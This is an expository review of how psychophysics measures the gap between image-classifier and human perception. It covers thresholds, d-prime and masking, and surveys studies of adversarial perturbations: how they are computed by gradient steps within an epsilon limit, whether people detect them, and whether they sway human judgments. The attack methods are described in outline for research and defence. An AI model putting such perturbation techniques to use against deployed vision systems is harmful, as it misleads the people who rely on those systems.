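# Using psychophysics to measure how far model perception diverges from human perception

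## What psychophysics measures and what an adversarial perturbation is

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures perception by changing a stimulus in controlled steps and counting an observer's responses. For most of the field's history the observer was a person or an animal, but it can also be an artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers called weights. Researchers give the same images to people and networks to find out what each responds to that the other does not. This matters in practice because a person who checks an AI system's judgment against the image assumes that both respond to much the same things.

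In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave an early and strong reason to doubt that assumption. They took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly, and computed a faint pattern to add to each one. The altered photographs looked unchanged, but AlexNet labelled all the ones shown in the paper as ostriches. The average distortion across 64 images was 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, which is less than 2 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The team called such images adversarial examples.

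Szegedy and colleagues ran tests on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A tailored distortion of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51 per cent. They measured the network's performance but ran no experiment on human observers, and judged by eye that people would not notice the tailored changes.

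### Thresholds, tasks and d-prime

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much contrast a person needs to recognise an object. One standard procedure fixes several contrast levels, runs a block of trials at each, and plots the proportion of correct answers against contrast. The S-shaped curve through the points is the psychometric function, which Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write as

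ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus, and F rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. The guess rate γ is the success rate with no signal. In a forced-choice task, where the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers, it equals 1 divided by the number of answers. The lapse rate λ accounts for the few mistakes caused by blinks and slips, which happen however strong the stimulus is. The threshold is the strength at which F reaches a chosen level, usually one half, and the slope there measures how quickly performance improves. At that usual level, the threshold corresponds to about 75 per cent correct with two possible answers and about 53 per cent with sixteen.

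Lapses can spoil a measurement. In one of Wichmann and Hill's examples, a single wrong answer on the last trial of a 50-trial block at the highest stimulus level cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the analyst assumes that observers never lapse. Allowing a small lapse rate λ brings the slope back to 1.062.

Another weakness of proportion correct is that, in yes/no tasks, it depends partly on how readily the observer says "yes". The observer gets one stimulus per trial and reports whether it contains the signal. A "yes" when the signal is present is a hit, and a "yes" when it is absent is a false alarm. Someone who answers "yes" every time gets every hit without perceiving anything. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how radiologists in the 1940s were puzzled that colleagues read the same X-ray differently. They disagreed partly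 because some were readier than others to call an image positive.

Signal detection theory separates that readiness from the ability to perceive. It assumes that each trial gives the observer a single noisy quantity of evidence, higher on average when the signal is there, and that the observer says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a private criterion. Sensitivity, or d-prime (d′), is the distance between the average evidence with and without the signal, in units of the noise's standard deviation:

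d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z(p) gives the point that has a proportion p of the area under the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of an observer with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without a signal. The observer's d′ is z(0.783) − z(0.35) = 0.784 − (−0.385) = 1.169. An observer who reports a signal more readily, with 90 per cent hits and about 54 per cent false alarms, would have the same d′. A d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart.

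In a two-alternative forced choice both stimuli appear, side by side or one after the other, and the observer says which contained the signal. Now the observer compares two noisy quantities, whose difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one, and the formula becomes

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, an observer with a d′ of 2.00 in a yes/no task should get 92 per cent right in the two-alternative version. A task that shows one image and offers two labels for it needs the yes/no formula instead, with one label standing in for "yes", although experimenters often call that task a two-alternative choice too. The paired version is not wholly free of bias either, because people often favour one of the two intervals, as Landy notes.

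Most image classifiers have no internal noise and give the same output for the same image every time, so a d′ for a network has to come from variation across images or from noise that the experimenter adds.

The last tool is the brief, masked presentation. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) used it in a matched task for people and three networks. Each human trial began with a fixation square for 300 milliseconds. The image followed for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of high-contrast noise (the mask) for another 200, and the observer had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as knife, bear or truck. Signals in the brain travel both forwards from the eye and backwards from later stages to earlier ones, but in these networks they only travel forwards. Masking limits the backward signals as far as a behavioural method can. Short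 exposure also makes people err, and without errors there would be little to compare. As contrast fell from full to 1 per cent, human accuracy dropped from above 90 per cent to the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing.

### Computing a perturbation

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Every layer of the network takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives one score per class, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. During training, a procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label and computes a loss, which is large when the correct class has a low probability. It then calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a tiny change in each weight, and adjusts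 the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

An attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual aims. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct class, regardless of which class replaces it. A targeted attack raises the probability of one chosen wrong class, such as "clock" for a picture of an elephant. Either attack may move each pixel value at most epsilon (ε) levels from its original value.

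A common method moves every value one small step up or down, as determined by the gradient, then pulls back any value that has changed by more than ε or left the 0 to 255 range, and repeats. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it, by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for that label. Their figure of 0.0065 is an average distortion, while ε is the maximum change allowed to each value, so sizes reported under the two approaches can't be compared directly.

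The gradient also explains why random noise is so much weaker than a computed perturbation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Noise pushes some of them in a direction that increases the classifier's error and others in a direction that reduces it, so the effects largely cancel. A computed perturbation pushes nearly all of them in the direction that increases the error.

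Adversarial perturbations computed from one network's gradient often cause errors in other networks too, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained small networks on each. Perturbations computed for one network caused errors on 26.2 per cent of images in a network of a different shape trained on the same half, and on 5.9 per cent in a network of the same shape trained on the other half. Random noise of similar size caused errors on between 2 and 3 per cent. When the team scaled the perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, the two rates rose to 98 and 43 per cent, while the rate for noise of that size stayed below 3 per cent. The second pair of networks had no training images in common, so the perturbations cannot depend only on the details of one training run or one set of examples. Transfer between networks does not show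 whether the same perturbations affect people.

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which adds perturbed images, with their correct labels, to the training data. In its modern form, each training step searches for the perturbation within ε that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image. A model that keeps much of its accuracy under attack is called robust. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version, with a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples, and brought a small MNIST network's ordinary test error below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent using a standard penalty on large weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that this was impractical at the time because it required a slow optimisation inside every training step. Faster gradient steps have since removed much of that obstacle,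 but networks are still vulnerable. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats this vulnerability as normal for the family of networks that includes AlexNet.

### Four ways for perception to diverge

Sensitivity to adversarial perturbations is only one way a model can differ from people. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) lists studies that compare models with people on overall accuracy, patterns of error, biases, and susceptibility to illusions and attacks. Sorting such experiments by the kind of mismatch they can detect helps in judging how far model perception diverges from human perception.

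- A model may react to something people ignore. The experimenter computes a perturbation, confirms that it changes the model's output, and then measures people's d′ for telling altered images from originals, or counts how often it sways their choice of label. These are different questions, since a person can see a perturbation perfectly well and still call the elephant an elephant.
- A model may ignore something people notice. Here the experimenter holds the model's internal response fixed and lets the image change. The products, called model metamers, are the same to the model, and the test is whether people can still recognise them.
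- A model and people may fail on different stimuli. Both get the same set of difficult images, often blurred, noisy or low in contrast. Two observers who each score 80 per cent may miss the same fifth of the images or entirely different ones, and a statistic called error consistency measures the overlap beyond chance.
- A model may group stimuli differently. People judge which images are alike, for instance by picking the odd one out of three, and the experimenter compares their choices with distances between the model's internal responses. No answer in such a task is wrong, so accuracy cannot reveal this mismatch at all.

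### What makes a comparison fair

A difference in behaviour between humans and models may come from the test rather than from perception. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction, originally about language, between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They know something about gravity but lack the motor control to show it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

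Firestone proposes several ways to even out the conditions. One is to give the machine human limits. A network reads the exact numbers in a file, while a person looks at a screen with limited acuity. Some perturbations are too small to change a single bit on an ordinary 8-bit display, so a person who misses one has not failed to process it. Another is to give people the machine's limits. A classifier must choose from its list of labels and cannot answer "grey bars on a swirly background", so people should choose from the same list.

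Sometimes a fair test needs different stimuli for people and networks. Earlier work had found that people's accuracy at recognising an object from a small crop of a photograph collapses once the crop shrinks past a critical size, whereas networks' accuracy declines gradually. But those crops had been chosen using experiments on people. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) chose crops using the network's own responses, and the network's accuracy collapsed in the same way. Firestone grants that people and networks needed different crops but regards this as the lesser difference, although it is the more important one for anyone asking which features a model relies on.

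Firestone also described a difference that seemed to remain after every accommodation, which was that networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. But Funke and colleagues took a network already trained on photographs, gave it 28,000 examples of each problem, and reached high accuracy on all of them. At most, networks and people differ in how easily they learn the task, though adults come to it with a lifetime of visual experience.

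Equal scores can mislead as badly as unequal ones. Funke and colleagues asked people and a network whether a drawing contained a closed outline. People were right 88 per cent of the time and the network 99.95 per cent. When the team changed the width or colour of the lines, which they expected to have little effect on people, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance. A second network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels came close to 90 per cent on the original drawings, so the task did not require following the whole outline.

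A fair comparison also needs a human ceiling, the level at which people agree with one another. A model that gives the same answer as a person on 78 per cent of images is close to the ceiling if two people agree on 80 per cent, but well below it if they agree on 98 per cent. The ceiling is an estimate, and sometimes a rough one because few people were tested. Geirhos and colleagues had between three and five observers in each experiment.

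Researchers must also choose how closely to copy the human procedure. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this choice with sensitivity to different wavelengths of light. A literal copy of the human experiment adjusts the energy of one coloured light until the network's response matches its response to another. An idealised version instead presents lights of equal energy and measures how far each one moves the network's internal response from a common reference. Literal copying keeps the human and network results comparable, but parts of a human procedure may have no counterpart in a network. For example, a network that processes a still image in one pass has no equivalent of a 200-millisecond exposure.

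Idealising avoids that problem, but the experimenter must then decide which layer to read and how to turn thousands of numbers into a single response. Vila-Tomás and colleagues warn that a clever enough read-out can make almost any layer look human. The retina contains all the information that the rest of the visual system uses, but it is not a good model of the rest of that system.

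## Can people see perturbations described as imperceptible?

Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye that nobody would notice their perturbations, and many later papers call theirs imperceptible without testing this on people. Experiments that do test it have had mixed results. In a survey using bird photographs, people missed nearly all changes of 1 level but spotted more than 80 per cent of changes of 8 levels, a common limit in attack papers.

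### Why pixel norms became the standard

An attack needs a rule for how much an image may change, and a computer must be able to apply that rule thousands of times without consulting anyone. Most researchers use a pixel norm, which sums up the size of a change in one number. If a perturbation changes the pixel values by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, its p-norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

The 1-norm adds up all the changes, and the 2-norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. Larger values of p give more weight to the largest changes. The infinity-norm counts only the largest change, so ε is a limit on this norm.

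Norms are convenient because an attack can stay within ε by clipping each value, but that doesn't mean they match what people see. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms fit human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

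### How norms compare with human judgments

Sen and colleagues reasoned that if a norm matched perception, all changes that people can only just notice would have the same norm, whatever their pattern. They prepared ten patterns of change for each of three photographs, which showed a panda, a macaw and a cat. They designed eight by hand, ranging from the red value of a single pixel to all 268,203 values in the image. The other two came from attacks on the classifier Inception V3. One attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step, and the other used many small steps.

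Participants started from the original photograph and pressed a key to strengthen the pattern until they could just notice a difference. They could return to the original at any time. The team recruited 68 online workers and put an obvious change at step 20 of four extra trials. It kept only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of that change every time.

The team compared pixel norms with three other kinds of measure:

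- Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's.
- Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and local structure.
- The last kind was the distance between Inception V3's internal responses to the two images.

*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, a later version of the paper, divides the largest just-noticeable distance by the smallest for each measure, so a perfect measure would score 1. The 3-norm came closest for the macaw (11.9) and the cat (11.2), and the infinity-norm for the panda (14). The 2-norm scored between 90 and 143, and the network's internal responses between 355 and 854. The 1-norm, earth mover's distance and structural similarity all scored above 10,000. The 2019 version, which used the spread of the distances instead, also ranked the 3-norm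 first.

Some of these ratios depend heavily on the choice of patterns. When one pattern changes a single value and another changes 268,203, their 1-norms are almost certain to differ at the point where people notice them. A stricter test in the same experiment compared two patterns that each changed 288 red values in the cat photograph. People noticed the change at a median of 37 levels when it was around the eyes and 62 when it was scattered at random. At equal strength the two patterns have the same p-norm for every p, so no choice of p can explain the difference.

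A fixed ε therefore allows some changes that people notice and excludes some that they don't. People noticed the FGSM pattern on the panda at 4 levels, half the usual limit of 8. On the cat, they did not notice a change to a small central rectangle until it reached 35 levels, although Inception V3 began to label the cat a lynx at 20. A defender who guards only against changes of up to 8 levels would miss that attack.

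Sen and colleagues list four limits of their work: they used only three photographs, could not say what the right measure is, studied only vision, and showed participants the original first, although a real inspector may not see it first. Their method also let each participant decide what counted as "just noticeable", so the thresholds depend on participants' caution as well as their eyesight.

Attacks with the same ε can also differ greatly in how visible their perturbations are. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at 40 images from four attacks, all with an ε of 16, and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84 per cent of the images from one attack and about 30 per cent from each of two others. The researchers had told them that exactly half the images were perturbed, although all of them were. Because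 everyone had to pick half, these percentages rank the attacks by visibility but do not measure how visible any of them is.

### Surveys of detection

The bird survey comes from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), which proposed a form of adversarial training that leaves the important parts of each image unperturbed. The 330 participants, recruited online, first saw examples of clean and perturbed images, then judged 50 images one at a time as perturbed or not. These were ten photographs, each shown clean and at ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8. People did poorly at the two lowest levels, but detected a majority of the perturbed images at 4 and more than 80 per cent at 8.

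An attack at the lowest level, with an ε of 1, cut an undefended network's accuracy on the same bird photographs from 73.7 per cent to 0.15 per cent. So although "imperceptible" is a poor description of many perturbations at 8 levels, smaller ones that people rarely see are enough to defeat such a network.

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested a wider range of attacks, reproducing 20 on six image collections. It gathered more than 30,000 human judgments, some with the original image available for comparison and some without. Most of the attacks were visible. Half were backdoor attacks, which plant a trigger such as a small patch or a colour filter, so the overall result covers more than faint noise.

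Some attacks don't limit changes by pixel norm and instead make large changes that are meant to look natural, such as recolouring a wall. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard procedure for testing these attacks and applied it to three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. The 346 participants first passed tests of colour vision and comprehension. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), which gave 34,600 ratings.

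A study may find no significant difference between real and altered images because it tested too few people, so that result does not show that the images look alike. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered images are within 0.2 points of each other. All six attacks failed by a wide margin. The least visible, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment. The most visible, Natural Color Fool, averaged −1.69, compared with 1.03 for the real photographs. It also had the highest success rate against the network, at 92 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for AdvPP. Yet a combined score from eight automated measures of image quality ranked Natural Color Fool as the best-looking of the six.

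Another of the six, cAdv, had done much better in an earlier test. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people saw pairs of altered and unaltered photographs for three seconds and picked the realistic one. They chose the altered image 47.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if they could not tell the difference. In the SCOOTER experiment, cAdv images averaged −1.67, against 0.92 for real photographs. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this may be because they attacked a robust model, which may take stronger changes to fool. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) also reports visible artefacts when an attack has to fool robust networks reliably. Viewing time may matter too, since SCOOTER participants could look for as long as they liked and took about six seconds per image.

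### Why a detection rate is not enough

The detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Suppose people flag 60 per cent of perturbed images. If they also flag 10 per cent of clean images, their d′ is about 1.5. If they flag 40 per cent of clean images, d′ is about 0.5, which means they can barely tell the two apart. If they flag 60 per cent of clean images, d′ is 0.

In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 participants judged whether single images were "natural and realistic", and accepted 77.3 per cent of those attacked with an ε of 16. The results cover three kinds of attacked image but no clean photographs, so d′ can't be calculated. If people accepted clean photographs at the same rate, d′ would be 0 and the attack would be invisible, but if they accepted 98 per cent of them, d′ would be about 1.3.

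Other studies come closer to supplying what the calculation needs:

- *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* used paired choices, so its percentages convert directly. For cAdv, d′ is about 0.09, and for a second attack that alters texture it is about 0.24.
- *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* includes a second experiment with 25 perturbed and 25 clean images, and measures accuracy on both. People flagged 42 per cent of perturbed images at an ε of 16 and 27.4 per cent at 8. Accuracy on clean images fell too, so false alarms rose as hits declined, and sensitivity dropped by more than the hit rate alone suggests.
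- Redgrave and Czajka plot the false-alarm rate on a graph but do not state it. With hits at 80 per cent, d′ would be about 1.7 if false alarms were 20 per cent, but only 0.8 if they were 50 per cent. The distinction is important here because four out of five images in their survey were perturbed, so a person who answered "perturbed" every time would have been right 80 per cent of the time.
- Fazlija and colleagues published their individual ratings, which allow a full calculation. Across all six attacks, real photographs averaged 0.87 and altered ones −1.26, with standard deviations of 1.30 and 1.17. Dividing the gap by the typical standard deviation gives a rough d′ of 1.7.

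Sen and colleagues included no trials in which the photograph stayed unchanged, so their thresholds cannot be converted at all.

### Detecting a change, noticing it and still recognising the object

Participants in all these experiments had to look for alterations or judge how natural an image seemed. Someone sorting photographs for another purpose has no such prompt, so the detection rates probably overstate how often an unsuspecting person would notice an attack. Researchers could test this directly by giving people an ordinary labelling job and asking only afterwards whether anything had looked wrong, but none of these studies used that design.

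Whether people still recognise the object is a separate question from whether they can see the perturbation. Benchmarks for robust models count a model as wrong whenever its answer differs from the original label. This scoring relies on the assumption that a small perturbation cannot change what the picture shows, so people will still recognise the object.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked that assumption on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Their best model kept 73.71 per cent accuracy on 10,000 test images under a standard set of attacks with an ε of 8, a record at the time. It misclassified the other 2,629 attacked images. Three members of the research team labelled each of these, marked their confidence as low or high, and then did the same for the clean versions.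 GPT-4, a language model, also labelled the attacked images.

The three people's average accuracy was 25 per cent lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the model. Some of these images had gained features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals lacked. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

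If people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90 per cent. A target of 100 per cent robust accuracy is then a mistake on this benchmark, because a model could reach it only by diverging from human perception and giving the original label to images in which people see something else. Removing the invalid images, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose, raises their model's score to 79.5 per cent and the human estimate to 96.5 per cent. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images do not explain why the model falls so far short of people.

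The 90 per cent figure is only a rough estimate of the human ceiling. It comes from three members of the research team who knew the image collection. They also made mistakes on the clean versions, so the perturbations cannot account for all their errors. The team's forecasts of how robustness grows with model size, data and computing power level off near 90 per cent too, but with so few labellers the match may be partly luck. The comparison also favours people, because the attacks targeted only the network's weaknesses.

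## Do the same perturbations shift human judgments?

A perturbation that pushes a network's answer towards "cat" also pushes people's answers that way, but far more weakly. People may respond to it without noticing it. Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations of at most 2 levels. People chose the image that the perturbation favoured on 52 per cent of trials, when guessing would give 50, and a network chose it on 85.3 per cent. Earlier experiments had suggested anything from broad agreement to none, depending on the images, the answer options and how researchers counted agreement.

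### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues ran the first thorough test in 2018, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so they relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. They computed each perturbation on ten networks together, because one that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. In front of each network they placed a layer that blurs the image as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre of gaze, so that the perturbations wouldn't rely on fine detail that people can't see.

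The photographs came in three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The team perturbed each photograph towards the other class in its pair, with an ε of 32, four times the usual limit and large enough to see. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten noise masks of 20 milliseconds each, and pressed one of two buttons to name the object. The brief exposure made it easier to detect a small effect of the perturbation on their answers.

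People might do worse on perturbed images simply because the images are messier. As a control, the team turned some perturbations upside down before adding them. Flipping keeps a perturbation's strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the object. On two networks outside the original ten, upright perturbations succeeded between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, while flipped ones changed the answer on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images.

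People made more errors with upright perturbations than with flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, who later reported the same data, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

Stronger evidence came from trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, the team might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", with an ε of 40, and ask people to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, people chose the label the perturbation targeted more than half the time. They would have chosen each label equally often if the perturbation had only degraded the picture. They also answered fastest in the group with the strongest bias, which suggests that they were not just confused.

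Elsayed and colleagues assumed that anyone with unlimited time would still see the original object. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by showing 50 people the cat and dog images with no time limit. Participants still mislabelled 13.5 per cent of the images with upright perturbations and 8.9 per cent of those with flipped ones. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from large perturbations covering parts of the animal that people needed to see.

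### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can tell what a network would call an image. They recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments, told them that a machine had given surprising answers to images that other researchers had made to fool networks, and asked what the machine had said. Many of the images were abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, rather than perturbed photographs. For example, AlexNet labels one golden blob "bagel".

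When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they matched the network 74 per cent of the time. They still tended to match it when the alternative was the network's own second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob, and when they chose from all 48 labels at once. They did about as well when they were asked "What is this?" instead of being asked to think like a machine.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how Zhou and Firestone measured agreement, which was mainly by the share of people who matched the network more often than chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so a person with two matches counted as agreeing. By this method, 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. Of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels,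 none matched the network on even half of the images.

The table sets Zhou and Firestone's measure beside the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated.

| Images and task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
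| Abstract patterns, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Abstract patterns, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static, pick one of 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Agreement above chance was widespread but often small. This was clearest for the altered digits, where 89 per cent of people beat chance but average agreement was only 5 points above chance. The changes to the digits and photographs were the most like ordinary adversarial perturbations, but they were easy to see. Some digits had 14 per cent of their pixels altered, and the patches of noise in the photographs sometimes looked like tiny versions of the object named in the network's label. Zhou and Firestone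 doubted that people could decipher faint changes spread over a whole photograph, such as a well-known perturbation that makes a network label a panda as a gibbon.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments to find out where the agreement came from.

- **Answer options.** A network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano". The researchers offered people that label alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit an orange curve too. Across ten such images, people matched the network 28.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25. With randomly chosen alternatives they matched it 49.8 per cent of the time.
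- **Choice of image.** Several different patterns can all get the label "penguin" from a network with equal confidence. For each of ten labels, the researchers used the pattern that people had rated most like the object, or the one they had rated least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the best patterns and below chance for the worst.
- **Method of generation.** With static-like patterns made to fool a network trained on handwritten digits, agreement was at chance. The researchers also made their own static to fool two networks trained on photographs, AlexNet and ResNet-18, and people did not beat chance on a single image.
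- **Agreement between networks.** The last experiment used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People's agreement with that label was above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when they were tempting.

The researchers picked the tempting labels by their own judgment, and a different choice might have changed the figure. But the networks chose from all 1,000 labels, including the tempting ones, and still gave their answers with high confidence. Colour and curvature can help a person rule out "baseball" but are rarely enough to single out "volcano". Zhou and Firestone's use of random alternatives made these partial clues look more informative than they are.

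None of this overturns the 2018 result, which came from perturbed photographs with a matched control. Dujmović and colleagues accepted it but stressed that people's accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent, while networks mislabelled the same images with high confidence. It remained unclear whether perturbations of the size attackers normally use would affect people at all.

### Comparing two versions of one photograph

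In an ordinary photograph, the object largely determines people's answers, which hides any faint influence from a perturbation. To avoid this, Veerabadran and colleagues, a team that included several of the 2018 researchers, showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side. People could look for as long as they liked before saying which version looked more like, say, a cat. Because both versions showed the same object, the object gave people no reason to choose one over the other.

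They counted the 2018 study as Experiment 1 and listed three weaknesses in it. Its perturbations were larger than usual and may have hidden parts of the object. With only two labels to choose from, a person who could no longer make out a dog might answer "cat" without seeing anything cat-like. The trials in which both labels were wrong partly addressed this last problem, but they used an even larger ε.

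The next three experiments used ε values of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each had about 390 online participants, divided among four target classes or pairs of classes. Everyone judged 96 pairs of images, plus eight pairs with an obvious answer as an attention check. The team computed the perturbations on six networks and made them withstand rotation, rescaling and shifting, because participants would view the images on different screens and from different distances.

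In Experiment 2, both versions came from a photograph of the target class. For a photograph of a cat, one perturbation raised the networks' score for "cat" and the other lowered it. People chose the raised version about 4 percentage points more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They may have done so simply because raising the score sharpened the picture and lowering it blurred the picture, so the cat in the raised version looked more like a cat.

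To deal with this, Experiment 3 used two versions of a photograph of something other than a cat. One had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right, which kept its strength and texture the same. People still favoured the unflipped version, by about 6 points. They might have been picking whichever image looked stranger, since a perturbation can be easier to see in one position than in another. A separate test found that the unflipped versions did look more distorted, but the team's analysis indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

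Experiment 4 tested whether people were just picking the more distorted image. It used two versions of each image, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people had to choose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. Anyone who always picked the more distorted version would be right for one question and wrong for the other, and score 50 per cent overall. People again favoured the predicted image by about 6 points, so their choices must have depended on the question.

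The remaining concern is that the task was strange, since people had to say which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a plain-language account of the study, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. This confusion adds noise and can weaken an effect, but it would not make people favour the predicted image.

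The bias grew with ε and appeared for every target in all three experiments. It was also statistically reliable at an ε of 2 alone. Across individual images, however, the bias in people correlated only weakly (0.13 to 0.29) with the bias in a network that was not used to make the perturbations. Networks predict the direction of the average human response much better than they predict which images will sway people most.

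### Which networks' perturbations sway people more?

Experiment 5 compared two families of network. Convolutional networks pass small filters over neighbouring pixels, a design inspired by the visual system. Self-attention networks cut the image into patches and let each patch use information from all the others, a method from language processing. Veerabadran and colleagues trained both kinds on the same data, and the two reached almost equal accuracy, 86.3 per cent for the convolutional model and 86.6 per cent for the self-attention model.

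The 396 participants saw two perturbed versions of an image, one from a convolutional network and one from a self-attention network, both with an ε of 16 and aimed at the same class. They chose the self-attention version between 60 and 63 per cent of the time. When the team tested each kind separately, using the two-question design of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted image 51.5 per cent of the time with convolutional perturbations and 52.5 per cent with self-attention ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

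The researchers suggest that self-attention networks represent images more like people do because they rely more on shape. On a standard test that sets shape against texture, the self-attention model classified images by shape 46.9 per cent of the time and the convolutional model 41.7 per cent. The self-attention model's perturbations also contained more edges, and people tended to slightly prefer the version with stronger edges.

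Those edges could also explain the preference if people just picked the picture with more visible structure. Both images in each pair were perturbed toward the same class, so the experiment had no reversed question to detect this. The team found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of images, but that does not rule out a difference in structure. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how networks resemble people than Experiment 4 is about whether perturbations sway human judgments.

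### How large is the shift?

The figures of 52 per cent for people and 85.3 per cent for a network come from Experiment 4, at an ε of 2. The network had played no part in computing the perturbations. Since each trial offered two images, the paired formula for d′ applies:

people: d′ = √2 × z(0.52) ≈ 0.07

network: d′ = √2 × z(0.853) ≈ 1.48

These d′ values are rough because they are converted from averages. People and images vary, and the d′ of an average is not the average of the separate d′ values. But the gap is about twentyfold, so a more careful calculation is unlikely to close it. Across all four perturbation sizes, people chose the predicted image about 56 per cent of the time, which gives a d′ of only about 0.2.

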